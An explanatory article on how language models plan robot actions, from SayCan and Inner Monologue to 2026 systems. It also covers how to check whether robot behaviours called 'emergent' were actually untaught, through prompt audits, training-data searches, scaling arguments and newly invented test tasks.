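# Untaught capabilities in robots planned by language models, and how to verify them

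## How a language model plans for a robot

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Since 2022, roboticists have used such models as planners. A person gives the robot an instruction in ordinary language, and the model chooses the steps that should carry it out, one at a time. The instruction can be as loose as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" Older planning software needs somebody to write down in advance what each action requires and what it changes. A language model instead uses everyday knowledge from its training text, such as the fact that sponges are good for spills.

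However, the model cannot tell from text alone whether there is a sponge on the counter, whether the robot's gripper can hold it, or whether the last attempt to pick it up worked. Most of the engineering described below gives the model this information. The details matter because robots built this way sometimes do things that nobody trained or prompted them to do, such as switching tasks when a user changes their mind. Readers can judge a report of such behavior only if they know what went into the model and what came out.

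### Instructions, skills and observations

Two papers from Google's robotics group set the pattern for this kind of planning. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a planning system for a wheeled, one-armed robot in an office kitchen. A few months later, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added feedback to the planner on the outcome of each step.

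Their formulation starts with an instruction, i, and a library of skills, πₖ. A skill is a short action that the robot can already perform, and each one has a text description, ℓₖ, such as "pick up the sponge". Many skills use a motor policy, a trained network that turns camera images into arm and gripper movements. The kitchen robot's policies for handling objects were trained on 68,000 demonstrations, in which people steered robots with virtual-reality controllers, and 12,000 successful attempts by robots acting on their own. Other skills use ordinary software to drive the robot with a map or put objects down along a computed path. The planner has no access to the policies or software. It works with the skill descriptions and text observations, o, about the scene, the last action or the user's wishes.

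### SayCan's scoring rule

A language model that writes freely may suggest a sensible step that the robot cannot carry out, such as fetching a vacuum cleaner when there is none. SayCan avoids this by using the model to score each description in the library. The score, p(ℓ | i), is the probability that the model assigns to the description as the continuation of the text so far.

This number measures how well a sentence fits the instruction. A second number, p(c | s, ℓ), estimates the chance that the skill will reach completion, c, if the robot starts it from the present state of the world, s. Roboticists call this an affordance. SayCan multiplies the two and runs the skill with the largest product:

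next skill = the π for which p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i) is largest

If a skill that succeeds advances the instruction with probability p(ℓ | i), and a skill that fails does not advance it, then the product is proportional to the chance that choosing the skill helps. It is safer to treat the product as a ranking than as a true probability, because the model's score also depends on wording. Ahn and colleagues note that a misspelling, or "a" where "an" belongs, can distort the score.

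Suppose the user has reported the spill, and no sponge is in view. The numbers here are invented:

| Skill description | Model's probability for the words | Chance that it works now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| go to the trash can | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

"Pick up the sponge" is by far the most likely sentence, but it ranks last because there is no sponge in front of the camera yet. The robot drives away to find one, and the software adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores the whole library again. Once a sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85, which would give that skill the highest score. The cycle repeats until "done" scores highest.

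SayCan's estimates of whether an action will work vary a good deal in quality, and some of what looks like the planner's good sense about its surroundings is a constant set by an engineer. For picking, the estimates come from a value function, a network trained by trial and error in simulation with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its output tracks the chance of success. SayCan rescales this output using hand-set thresholds, treating a raw value of 0.2 or less as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain. For driving, the estimate depends on distance. For putting an object down, it is always 1, so the language model has to place "put down" after "pick up". "Done" always gets 0.1, so that the robot stops when nothing else is feasible.

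### Few-shot prompts and fixed weights

SayCan uses a few-shot prompt to get the language model to answer in numbered skills, which it would be unlikely to do without guidance. A few-shot prompt places a handful of solved examples before the instruction, and the model continues in the same format. In each of SayCan's 17 examples, a person makes a request and the robot answers with a numbered list of skills that ends in "done".

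The examples influence content as well as format. Ahn and colleagues warn that if all the examples were about apples, the scores for apples would be off. This is in-context learning, in which a model's behaviour changes because of its context, the text (and, in newer models, images) it is currently working from. The effect disappears when the examples are removed, because the weights, the numbers inside the network set by training, do not change.

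Huang and colleagues left the language model's weights unchanged mainly because they wanted to know how far it could use feedback without additional training. There were also practical reasons. For their tabletop robots, the planner was OpenAI's InstructGPT, which they reached over the internet through the company's programming interface. Keeping the planner separate from the motor policies also makes it easy to swap in a better language model. Fixed weights also help anyone who wants to check a claim later. If the robot behaves differently at step nine than at step two, the planner has not learned anything in the usual sense, so the cause must be the context, the state of the room or chance. A person can at least print out and read the context.

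### Three kinds of feedback

After the robot tries to pick up the sponge, SayCan adds "pick up the sponge" to the text whether or not the gripper closed on anything. The affordance estimates respond to the new camera image, but the language model continues from a text in which the robot is already holding the sponge. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by adding three kinds of observations to the text between skills.

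Success detection reports whether the last skill succeeded. In the kitchen, a network compares camera images from before and after the attempt with the skill's description, and the software inserts "[success: no]" if the network's estimate of success is too low. A second network predicts from the same two images which skill in the library the robot just performed, and the attempt counts as a success only if that prediction matches the skill attempted. A false "no" causes an unnecessary retry, but a false "yes" is worse because the planner continues from a wrong account of the room and nothing flags the error.

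The planner receives passive scene descriptions in a fixed format, without requesting them. In the kitchen, a person supplied a list of visible objects, such as "[scene: coke can, apple]". On a simulated tabletop, a program with access to every block's exact position listed the sub-goals the robot had achieved so far.

Active scene description gives the planner answers to its own questions. After each skill, the model writes either "and continue" or "and ask". If it writes "and ask", it then writes a question, and a person replies in their own words. The reply may give a fact about the counter or change the task. In one of the prompt's examples, the user is brought a tea and then requests an energy bar too. Because the prompt includes this example, a robot's response to a mid-task request may not be untaught.

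### One task from start to finish

The kitchen version of Inner Monologue keeps SayCan's rule for choosing skills but gives the language model more context. Let xₙ be the full context at step n, which consists of the few-shot prompt, the instruction, and the sequence (ℓ₀, o₀, ℓ₁, o₁, …, ℓₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁) of skills chosen so far, each followed by its feedback. The planner picks the skill with the largest p(c | sₙ, ℓ) × p(ℓ | xₙ). The affordance estimates influence the choice but never appear in the context.

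Huang and colleagues' kitchen prompt includes an example that goes through the whole planning loop. The user has finished a drink and wants it thrown away and a Mountain Dew brought instead, but doesn't say what the finished drink was. The plan starts with a guess, "find a sprite", and the robot drives to where a Sprite should be. The next step is "pick up the sprite". An accurate affordance estimate should give this step a low score when no Sprite is in view, but the example covers the case where the step is chosen anyway. The scene description then lists only a Coke.

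That word is now in the context, and it makes "pick up the coke" a likely continuation. The motor policy runs, the gripper misses, and "[success: no]" goes into the text along with another scene list that still shows the Coke. Other examples in the prompt repeat the skill when an attempt fails and the object is still there, and this one does too. No failure mark follows the second attempt. In the remaining lines, the robot goes to the trash, puts down the Coke, finds the Mountain Dew, picks it up, brings it over and puts it down, and the text ends with "done".

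The prompt contains both moves that look clever here, switching objects and retrying. A robot that later does the same in a real kitchen is following a pattern it was shown.

### Four ways to connect a model to a robot in 2026

Planners can now take in images as well as text and write working programs, which allows other ways of connecting them to a robot. These methods differ in what the planner outputs and in how much trained motor control lies between that output and the robot's joints.

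Some planners still choose skills from a library. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) call this skill orchestration in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a study from Apple. They say its main constraint is that the planner, though it can revise the plan any number of times, cannot command anything finer than the available skills and inherits their faults.

A planner can also write control code, a program that reads the sensors and issues the commands itself. One advantage is speed, since a finished program doesn't have to wait for the model. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from Anthropic, reports that controlling a legged robot in real time takes roughly 83 commands a second, while a language model manages less than one. However, if the model writes the program before the task begins and then takes no further part, the code can react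 to the sensors but nobody reconsiders the strategy.

In the third arrangement, the planner directs a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which is a motor policy built by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it further on robot data. Google coined the term in 2023 for its RT-2 system. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, RT-2 takes an instruction and a camera image and outputs a short row of numbers that encodes where the gripper should go, how it should turn and how far it should open. The arm moves a few inches, and the cycle repeats with a new image, perhaps dozens of times for one task. Google's training data included more than 130,000 tasks that people had performed by remote control.

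In the tests by Berman and colleagues, the VLA proposes each movement as seven numbers, and the planner accepts them, adjusts them or substitutes its own. The planner can also give the VLA new instructions. A planner can supervise much less closely by giving the VLA a sub-goal in words and leaving every movement to it.

Finally, the planner can give movement targets directly. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup for a simulated two-armed robot, with general models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the planner. On each turn the model receives three camera images, the position of both arms and the number of steps left. It then calls a function with up to 14 numbers: for each arm, three coordinates, three angles and a gripper opening. Geometric software with no trained network works out the joint movements. If the target is out of reach, the model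 gets an error message and the arms stay still. Otherwise the arms move, and the next turn includes the gripper's remaining distance from the target. There is no "pick up" function, since that would solve part of the task outside the model.

Bagherieh and colleagues have the model send whole trajectories through short pieces of Python. This is close to writing control code, except that the model can look at the result of each piece before writing the next. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a general coding agent reads the robot's documentation, keeps scripts and notes in a workspace, and runs programs that submit targets to the robot's controller. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, likens the model to a puppeteer, working from the cloud with no special tuning for the body it controls. He names the delay between commands as one of the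 limits.

A VLA and a planner of this last sort can both output gripper positions, but they differ in their training. Zhang and colleagues require that no learned policy sit between the model and the robot and that nobody fine-tune the model on the robot or the task for the evaluation. Their rule does not cover what the model's maker included in its earlier training, which is harder to find out.

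The loop from 2022 is still recognisable in this newer work, but o now includes pictures and measurements. The report on where the gripper ended up serves as part of success detection, and camera images on every turn replace the typed list of objects. In Bagherieh and colleagues' system, however, an image enters the context only when the model's own code displays it, so the model has to request a view of the scene.

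The harness is all the software that arranges this, including the prompt, the tools, the memory, the step limit and the format of commands. It also determines what drops out of the context. The harness that Zhang and colleagues used keeps all the text of an episode but only the two most recent sets of images, and by default it allows 100 calls to the model. Such choices can make two robots with identical planners behave quite differently. A harness can also carry lessons from one task to the next without changing the model's weights. Bagherieh and colleagues tried a version with a folder that the model reads at the start of every episode and where it can save any notes and code that seem useful.

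## What counts as untaught, and how to check it

In section 4.4 of *Inner Monologue*, Huang and colleagues describe six behaviours that they call emergent because the prompt contained no similar example. Their planners switched tasks when a user changed the goal midway, proposed a new goal when the old one proved impossible, followed an instruction in Chinese, answered questions about a scene the robot had just rearranged, coped with feedback in an unfamiliar order, and coped with typos. The section illustrates these behaviours with individual episodes and gives no success rates. It cautions that they appeared with "varying levels of consistency", probably because of the limits of the language models of the time.

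This standard is fairly easy to meet. The language models' training text was surely full of typos and of people changing their minds. Huang and colleagues describe the tolerance for typos as inherited from the language model. So when somebody calls a robot's behaviour emergent, we should ask what they think was missing and what it was missing from.

### Four claims behind the word "emergent"

The word can make any of four claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

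| Claim about the behaviour | Evidence it needs | Who can supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the prompt | The complete context that the model received, and a careful reader | Anyone, if the developers publish it |
| Absent from the robot data | A search of the labels and recordings, and a decision about what counts as similar | Usually only the owner of the data |
| Absent from all training data | A search of everything in the training set, or a task invented after training ended | For existing tasks, almost nobody |
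| Appears abruptly as models grow | The same task given to many sizes of model and scored in more than one way | Laboratories with a family of models |

Researchers can rarely show that a task was absent from all of a model's training data. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains that test sets mostly come from the internet, training sets are internet-sized, and developers no longer disclose what their training sets contain. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a model has learned a general rule or is retrieving an answer from memory.

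Roboticists often don't need this claim. They use language models for their everyday knowledge, so they count it as a success when a robot does something that is common on the web but missing from the robot data. The useful idea for judging a robot is an untaught capability, meaning a behaviour that nobody showed in the prompt or trained into the robot system for that purpose. It combines the first two rows of the table. Clearing up a spilled drink can still count as untaught if the planner's language model was trained on text about spills, as long as the robot system wasn't trained to clear them up.

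Even this is harder to establish for the general models of 2026 than for motor policies that a laboratory trained itself, because only a general model's maker knows whether its training data included robot recordings or control code.

### Abrupt jumps and all-or-nothing scores

The claim that these abilities appear abruptly comes from research on language models in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As model size increases, scores stay near chance and then climb steeply. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights). Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

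The prompts in that arithmetic test included two solved examples. Huang and colleagues' criterion would rule the ability out because the prompt demonstrated it, but the ability counts under Wei and colleagues' definition. Researchers who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether the same behaviour is emergent.

Wei and colleagues worried about how to predict what larger models could do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so the GPT-3 result was not a lasting limit.

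In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score performance. Their argument extends easily to robots. If a plan has ten steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that a step succeeds | Average number of successful steps if all ten are tried | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
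|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The values in the middle column rise steadily. Those in the last column stay near zero and then rise sharply, although the planner did not change suddenly. *Brain in a Vat* adds that sampling only a few points on a steep curve makes the effect worse, because the curve then looks like a step.

A change in the harness can produce the same kind of jump. If the robot notices every failure and gets one more attempt at the step, a success rate of 0.80 per step becomes 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. The ten-step plan then succeeds 66% of the time instead of 11%, with the same planner and skills. Retries help less in practice, because a robot that misses a cup once may well miss it again for the same reason. Still, a large rise in completed tasks is weak evidence that the model has gained a new ability.

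Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six tasks they also measured cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The loss was already improving at model sizes where the ordinary scores were still near chance. But they called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't involve a long chain of steps.

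Multiple-choice questions are still scored all-or-nothing, as 1 or 0. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested whether this scoring caused the jump in performance. It rescored two sets of multiple-choice exam questions using the probability the model gave to the correct option, and again using the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Under both measures, performance still jumped when the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, fell below a certain level. The paper therefore proposes calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

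*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the mirage objection works against definitions of emergence based on unpredictability, since a smoother score can make an ability predictable. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still be called emergent if it jumps on one score but rises smoothly on another. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that a jump in test scores proves little, but it uses continuous measurements from inside the models instead and still reports discontinuities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

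Scoring probably explains many of the jumps, but not all of them. For robots, there is too little evidence to say much. Huang and colleagues used one language model for each of their setups, so their six behaviours can't show whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually as models grow. Google compared two sizes of its VLA, RT-2. With the same training method, the version with 5 billion parameters averaged 44% on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, and the version with 55 billion averaged 63%. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

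How abruptly a skill appears is not evidence of whether anyone taught it. Untaught skills can develop gradually, and a pass-or-fail test can make a skill look sudden even when the robot was trained on thousands of demonstrations of it.

### Auditing the prompt

Checking the prompt requires collecting and reading everything that entered the model's context: the standing instructions, solved examples, tool descriptions, task text, feedback, error messages, notes saved from earlier tasks, and remarks from people. If a user tells the robot that a block is too heavy and it then chooses a lighter one, the choice is partly due to the hint.

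Huang and colleagues made this check possible by printing their full prompts in an appendix. The kitchen prompt's example of the tea and the energy bar resembles the case of a user who replaces the goal halfway through and later asks for the old one back, without matching it exactly, so readers may reasonably disagree about whether it is "similar". The planner's response to "please stop" raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It wrote "done", a word that appeared at the end of solved examples, but by Huang and colleagues' account it had not been shown a request to stop.

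Inner Monologue also measures what happens when an example is missing. On a simulated tabletop, it tests four tasks covered by examples in the prompt and four that are not, with 50 attempts at each. With feedback about objects and progress, the planner succeeded 82% of the time at putting blocks into bowls of the matching colour and 86% at putting them into mismatched bowls, both absent from the prompt. On the other two new tasks, it managed only 26% at spreading the blocks over different corners and 6% at stacking them in a chosen corner. Plain stacking, one of the familiar tasks, also reached only 26%, so a task's physical difficulty seems to have mattered at least as much as its novelty. CLIPort, a motor policy trained directly on the familiar tasks and run without a language model planner, scored zero on all four new ones.

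An instructive prompt audit from 2026 concerns GPT-6 Astra. In one task set by Zhang and colleagues, the two-armed robot had to insert tubes into a rack. When the tube in the gripper blocked the view from that arm's wrist camera, Astra moved the other arm so that its camera could see the rack. Roboticists call this active perception, and on video it looks like clever improvisation.

However, the system message, the standing instructions given at the start of every episode, included advice to use an idle wrist camera to inspect the work area. Zhang and colleagues point this out and do not treat the episode as unguided discovery. The advice was general, so Astra still had to recognise when it applied and work out where to put the camera, but that is a smaller achievement than inventing the strategy. The researchers also caution that such episodes show that a behaviour can occur, not how often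 it does or whether it helps. Astra completed none of its 50 attempts at the tube task.

The same prompt contained a "task recipe", adapted from the benchmark's wiki, that described the task and its scoring stages but listed no movements. The trained robot policies in the comparison had no such text. This doesn't invalidate the results, but it does show that a "zero-shot" test, meaning one without solved examples, can still include quite a lot of help in the prompt. Rerunning the tube task without the sentence of camera advice would be a simple way to find out how much it contributed.

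### RT-2 and the picture of Taylor Swift

RT-2 is the clearest early example of a capability that the robot data didn't teach. Google's researchers placed a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with framed photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift, which it did. Karol Hausman, a member of the team, told Understanding AI that Swift had never appeared in the robot data, so the connection between her name and face had to come from the internet.

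The claim is easy to believe because the robot data was narrow. It came from 13 robots in office kitchens, and each demonstration was labeled with one of a few actions and the names of the objects involved. One of those actions was moving an object near another, so the robot had been trained on the movement, and the web data supplied the destination. Google's team had not expected web data to produce new movements, and it didn't. The robot did poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools and folding. Hausman later called the Swift episode a "pretty pathetic demonstration of what robots could do".

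The team also wrote instructions that depended on symbols, simple reasoning or recognising people, and ran each one five times. The larger version of RT-2 succeeded in 60% of these tests. RT-1, an earlier model that learned from the same robot data but did not start from a web-trained vision-language model, succeeded in 17%. This comparison is much better evidence than a video for the claim that the knowledge came from web training, though the two models also differ greatly in size.

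The celebrity tests on their own are weaker evidence. They used three instructions, for a total of 15 runs, and RT-2 succeeded in eight (53%). If all three portraits were on the counter each time, a robot that always took the can to a random portrait would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The symbol tests, such as moving a can to a particular number or placing it on a heart, showed a much wider gap, 82% to 16%.

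Google built a smaller RT-2 model on its language model PaLM-E, whose earlier training had included robot images paired with questions about planning. These images came without arm movements, but some could resemble the scenes in the tests of unfamiliar settings. Robot data can therefore enter a model before the stage that its developers call robot training.

### π0.7 and the air fryer

Hausman left Google and co-founded Physical Intelligence, which introduced a VLA called π0.7 in April 2026. The model was trained on far broader data than RT-2. The data comes from many kinds of robot, videos of people, the web, and recordings of earlier models' attempts, including failures. This breadth is meant to let the model combine skills in new ways, but it also makes claims of novelty much harder to check.

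The main example in Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement of the model, is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The company reports that when the robot was told only to load the sweet potato, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the task with commands such as "open the air fryer". The company then used transcripts of this coaching to train a second model that issues the commands, after which the robot could work without a person.

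These results support different claims. The first attempt was untaught but incomplete. In the coached attempts, a person supplied the plan, and the robot was untaught only in how to carry out each command on an unfamiliar appliance. The final system had learned the plan from the coaching, so its independence came from training, although nobody had to steer the arms to provide that training.

Press accounts suggest that the wording of instructions matters a great deal. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives a success rate of 5% without instructions on what to do and 95% with human guidance. In Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises*, the researcher Ashwin Balakrishna says success rose as the team reworded its instructions, without new data or changes to the model. This is strong evidence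 that π0.7 can follow detailed directions. But the prompt supplied a good part of the solution, so a prompt audit has to come before the data audit.

Physical Intelligence searched its training data and, after what it describes as "a lot of searching", found two episodes from a home in which a robot closes an air fryer. It also found some recordings from DROID, an open dataset made with a different robot, a single Franka arm. Such searches are slow because the labels may not match the search terms. A search for "close the air fryer" would have missed both home episodes, since one label describes pushing the frying basket into the "airfryer", spelled as one word, and the other describes putting the basket on the left side of the counter, with no mention of closing.

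Physical Intelligence published video of these episodes. In the DROID footage, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the Franka arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. The Decoder considers this structurally very close to loading a sweet potato. The company answers that the episodes look "quite different" from what its mobile robot did, and takes the result as a sign that the model assembles behaviours from separate pieces, much as a language model does with text.

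The reporter has the stronger argument about novelty. The data already included opening the appliance, putting something in it and closing it, so the model had to invent little of the task's outline. The company still has a point about the movements, because a different robot with a different body had to adapt those steps to a different object in a kitchen it had not seen. Copying the Franka arm's joint positions would not have worked.

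In the *π0.7* technical paper, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that with a dataset as large as theirs, it is practically difficult to determine which tasks are truly "seen" or "unseen". A related skill may appear in the data under another label, or occur by accident during another task. The model may be "remixing" what it has seen. They argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that in practice it makes little difference whether a behaviour is wholly new or a new combination of old parts.

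That is true for somebody who wants a sweet potato cooked, but it matters more to somebody who has to predict what the robot will do with the next appliance. If success depends on a close match in the data, the robot will probably fail with an appliance that has none, and the developers may not know in advance which appliances those are. Ai and colleagues' figures suggest that familiarity still matters, since success often exceeds 90% on seen tasks and falls to between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot.

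They also trained one version of the model without the most varied 20% of the robot data and another without a random 20%, so that both learned from the same amount. On short tasks for which the company had collected no data, the version without the varied data did markedly worse. So variety in the training data helps with new tasks, separately from the amount of data. This doesn't settle the air fryer dispute, because the varied data could help either by teaching general skills or by happening to contain close matches. Retraining without the two home episodes and the DROID footage would be a more direct test, but an expensive one for a single appliance.

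A better case for untaught behaviour in π0.7 is folding shirts with a pair of heavy UR5e industrial arms. The company had plenty of folding data from a smaller robot but none from this one. That absence is much easier to verify, because it concerns one task on one robot, and the company knows which robots it used to collect laundry data. The model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who had also never folded a shirt with these arms. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, while operators of the smaller robot usually tilted the gripper. Since the model had been thoroughly taught to fold, the untaught part was adjusting to a different robot, at least for this task.

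### TwinFlipper and other invented tasks

Researchers have less need to search for old examples if they can invent a task that did not exist when the model was trained. Many standard exercises in robot control, such as balancing a pole, appear often in the text that language models learn from, so a model that writes a good pole-balancing program may be reproducing one from its training data. For Anthropic's robotics tests, Berman and colleagues invented a game called TwinFlipper and kept two of the standard exercises for comparison.

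TwinFlipper resembles a pinball machine. The model controls a set of flippers and tries to maximise the ball's airtime, the total time it spends above a certain height without touching anything before it drops below the flippers. Controlled bounces produce far more airtime than the obvious approach of hitting the ball as hard as possible. Berman and colleagues chose the game because it is chaotic and has few moving parts, and they state that it was new to all the models.

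The models could play by choosing each movement, by writing a control program in Python, or by training a small neural network to play for them. All of them did badly when choosing each movement. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent player, although it did relatively poorly with the other methods. First attempts at TwinFlipper and the pole were much alike across generations, except that Claude Mythos Preview often made a stronger first attempt on the pole, where memory could have helped. The newer Claude models did better than the older ones on later attempts, after seeing how the earlier attempts had gone. Because TwinFlipper is a new game, they are unlikely to have improved at it by recalling a ready-made solution.

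An invented game is new only as a whole. The models had surely read about pinball, gravity and Python, and probably about programs that keep a ball in the air. So TwinFlipper rules out a memorised solution to the game itself, but not training on related material. Its novelty is also temporary, because Anthropic described the game publicly in July 2026 and plans to release the code. A model trained afterwards may well have read about it.

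Berman and colleagues used an easier variation for the robot arm. They wrote three new tasks for scenes from LIBERO, a well-known set of simulated household tasks. They checked that MolmoAct, the VLA that the language models were supervising, could not complete any of the new tasks alone. If a language model and MolmoAct succeed together, the language model must have contributed something. Anyone with the software can repeat this check without access to the training data, but a failed baseline doesn't prove that the task was missing from MolmoAct's training, since policies also fail at tasks they were trained on.

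A tester can also choose a task that a robot would get wrong by repeating what it did in training. Ai and colleagues did this with π0.7. In their data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in the dish tub, so they asked π0.7 to do the reverse. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, having collected data only for the opposite direction. A model that repeats its training regardless of the instruction will fail both tasks, and the company's earlier models struggled. π0.7 did much better, although on the microwave task it relied on a second model that generated pictures of what each next stage should look like.

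## Changing course in the middle of a task

A robot may have to change course because its last action failed or because a person has changed the goal. After a failure, the robot needs another way to reach the same goal. When the goal changes, the robot should drop the old plan even if it is working. Papers tend to call both "replanning", but a robot can be good at one and bad at the other.

The planner changes course only when new text or images in its context shift the probabilities of the next step. After a missed grasp, SayCan's text still implies that the robot is holding the sponge, so the robot may drive to the sink and try to put down a sponge it isn't holding. Inserting "[success: no]" makes "pick up the sponge" the more likely next step. A remark from the user, such as "leave the sponge, I need a coke", raises the probability of "find a coke" in the same way.

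Unlike a failure report, a new goal contradicts the instruction at the top of the context, which makes it harder to handle in one respect. The old instruction stays in the text, along with every step the robot took to carry it out, and the model has to continue as if the new instruction had cancelled the old one.

### Recovering from a failed action

Huang and colleagues tested recovery in the kitchen with eight instructions, such as "put a coke in the top drawer". In some runs, a person made a skill fail by interfering while it was running. The robot could sometimes recover by trying again, but other times it needed a different skill. The researchers compared SayCan, whose planner gets no feedback, with two versions of Inner Monologue across 120 evaluations.

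| Tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking things up | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Picking up and driving | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Picking things up, with interference | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Picking up and driving, with interference | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, with interference | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
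| All tasks | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

SayCan did quite well until somebody interfered, and then it nearly always failed. Object lists helped most on tasks that involved driving, perhaps because the object the robot went to fetch might not be there. They didn't help when a person interfered with a drawer, where the robot may only need to try again.

The samples are small. The percentages are consistent with 12 successes in 39 runs for SayCan and 19 in 39 for the version with success reports alone, so the 120 evaluations seem to be the total for all three systems. The jump from 0% to 75% could then be based on as few as four runs per system, a change from zero successes to three, so the confidence interval would be very wide. The best results also depended on a person typing in the list of visible objects.

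The tabletop experiment shows more clearly what each kind of feedback does. An arm with a suction gripper had to finish a stack of three blocks, two of them already stacked, and to sort toy fruits from bottles. The camera couldn't see every object at the start, and Huang and colleagues added random errors to the arm's aim so that it sometimes missed. A planner that received only an initial list of objects succeeded in 20% of runs, with ten runs per task. Updating the list after every step raised this to 45%, and success reports alone raised it to 40%. With both, the arm finished the stack in all ten runs and the sorting in eight, or 90% overall. A run with both a hidden block and a missed grasp needs both kinds of feedback, because the updated list reveals the block and the success report makes the robot repeat the grasp. The planner was a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters,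 so this sort of recovery doesn't require a large model.

A success report covers only the last action, so it doesn't show whether that action undid an earlier one. In the simulated version, the arm could knock over its own half-built tower. It stacked all the blocks in 4% of trials when the planner received an object list, 10% when success reports were added, and 26% when the planner instead received a continually updated list of the sub-goals that were met. If a block fell, its sub-goal disappeared from the list, so the planner could have the arm put the block back.

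All of this recovery was taught by examples in the prompts. The prompt for the real tabletop arm contains five failed actions, and the robot repeats the action after each one. In the prompt for the simulation, a block disappears from the list of achieved sub-goals, and the robot moves it again. The experiments therefore measure how much feedback helps a planner whose prompt shows how to use it.

*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) later measured the effect of ignoring feedback by comparing planners that choose one action at a time with planners that choose up to five and carry them out without observing the results in between. The tests used two text-only simulations and EB-Habitat, a simulated household with camera images. Planning in batches lowered the average score, out of 100, from 88.8 to 83.6 and from 89.4 to 82.6 in the text simulations, and from 66.9 to 56.6 in EB-Habitat.

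Their remedy is to have the planner write down the result it predicts for each action. For example, it might predict "You move the glass cup to the oven" and then receive a message that the oven isn't open. Software compares the prediction with the actual result, and if they don't match, it discards the rest of the batch and requests a new plan. This brought scores back to about the level of planning one action at a time, while processing roughly two thirds as much text. It also beat a simpler rule of replanning only when the environment reported an error, by 3.7 and 5.2 points in the two tests that compared them. Some failures produce no error message, and checking predictions can catch those too. However, as Zhu and colleagues point out, an action can turn out exactly as predicted and still belong to a bad strategy.

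### More attempts and longer contexts

The general models of 2026 can recover from failed attempts without solved examples of retrying, and much of their progress seems to be in this ability. In the TwinFlipper and pole tests by Berman and colleagues, newer Claude models outperformed older ones mainly on later attempts. However, the simulation was reset before each new attempt, so a bad first try did no lasting damage, whereas a robot that drops and breaks a plate cannot undo the mistake.

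Practice also helped in a navigation test with no camera, in which a model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out all the robot's movements in advance. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, while Opus models improved more slowly. On a longer, harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence of movements and are not yet general planners.

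Berman and colleagues tested how much models rely on earlier turns within a task by removing most of them. On 40 robot-arm tasks, with 200 trials per condition, they kept the first ten turns and either the last 12 or the last six. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. Some weaker models improved, possibly because they handle long contexts poorly. Without the first turn, models stopped following basic conventions and got stuck in loops.

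On most of these tasks, the best next movement depends on where things are now, which a current image shows. But an image doesn't show a changed goal, such as a user's remark 30 turns ago that the red cup is for somebody else. Similarly, a planner can't follow the instruction "Finish the previous task" if its harness has deleted the previous task. The truncation test contained no such remarks, so it didn't measure whether models remember them, and its results don't show that a robot can safely forget earlier turns.

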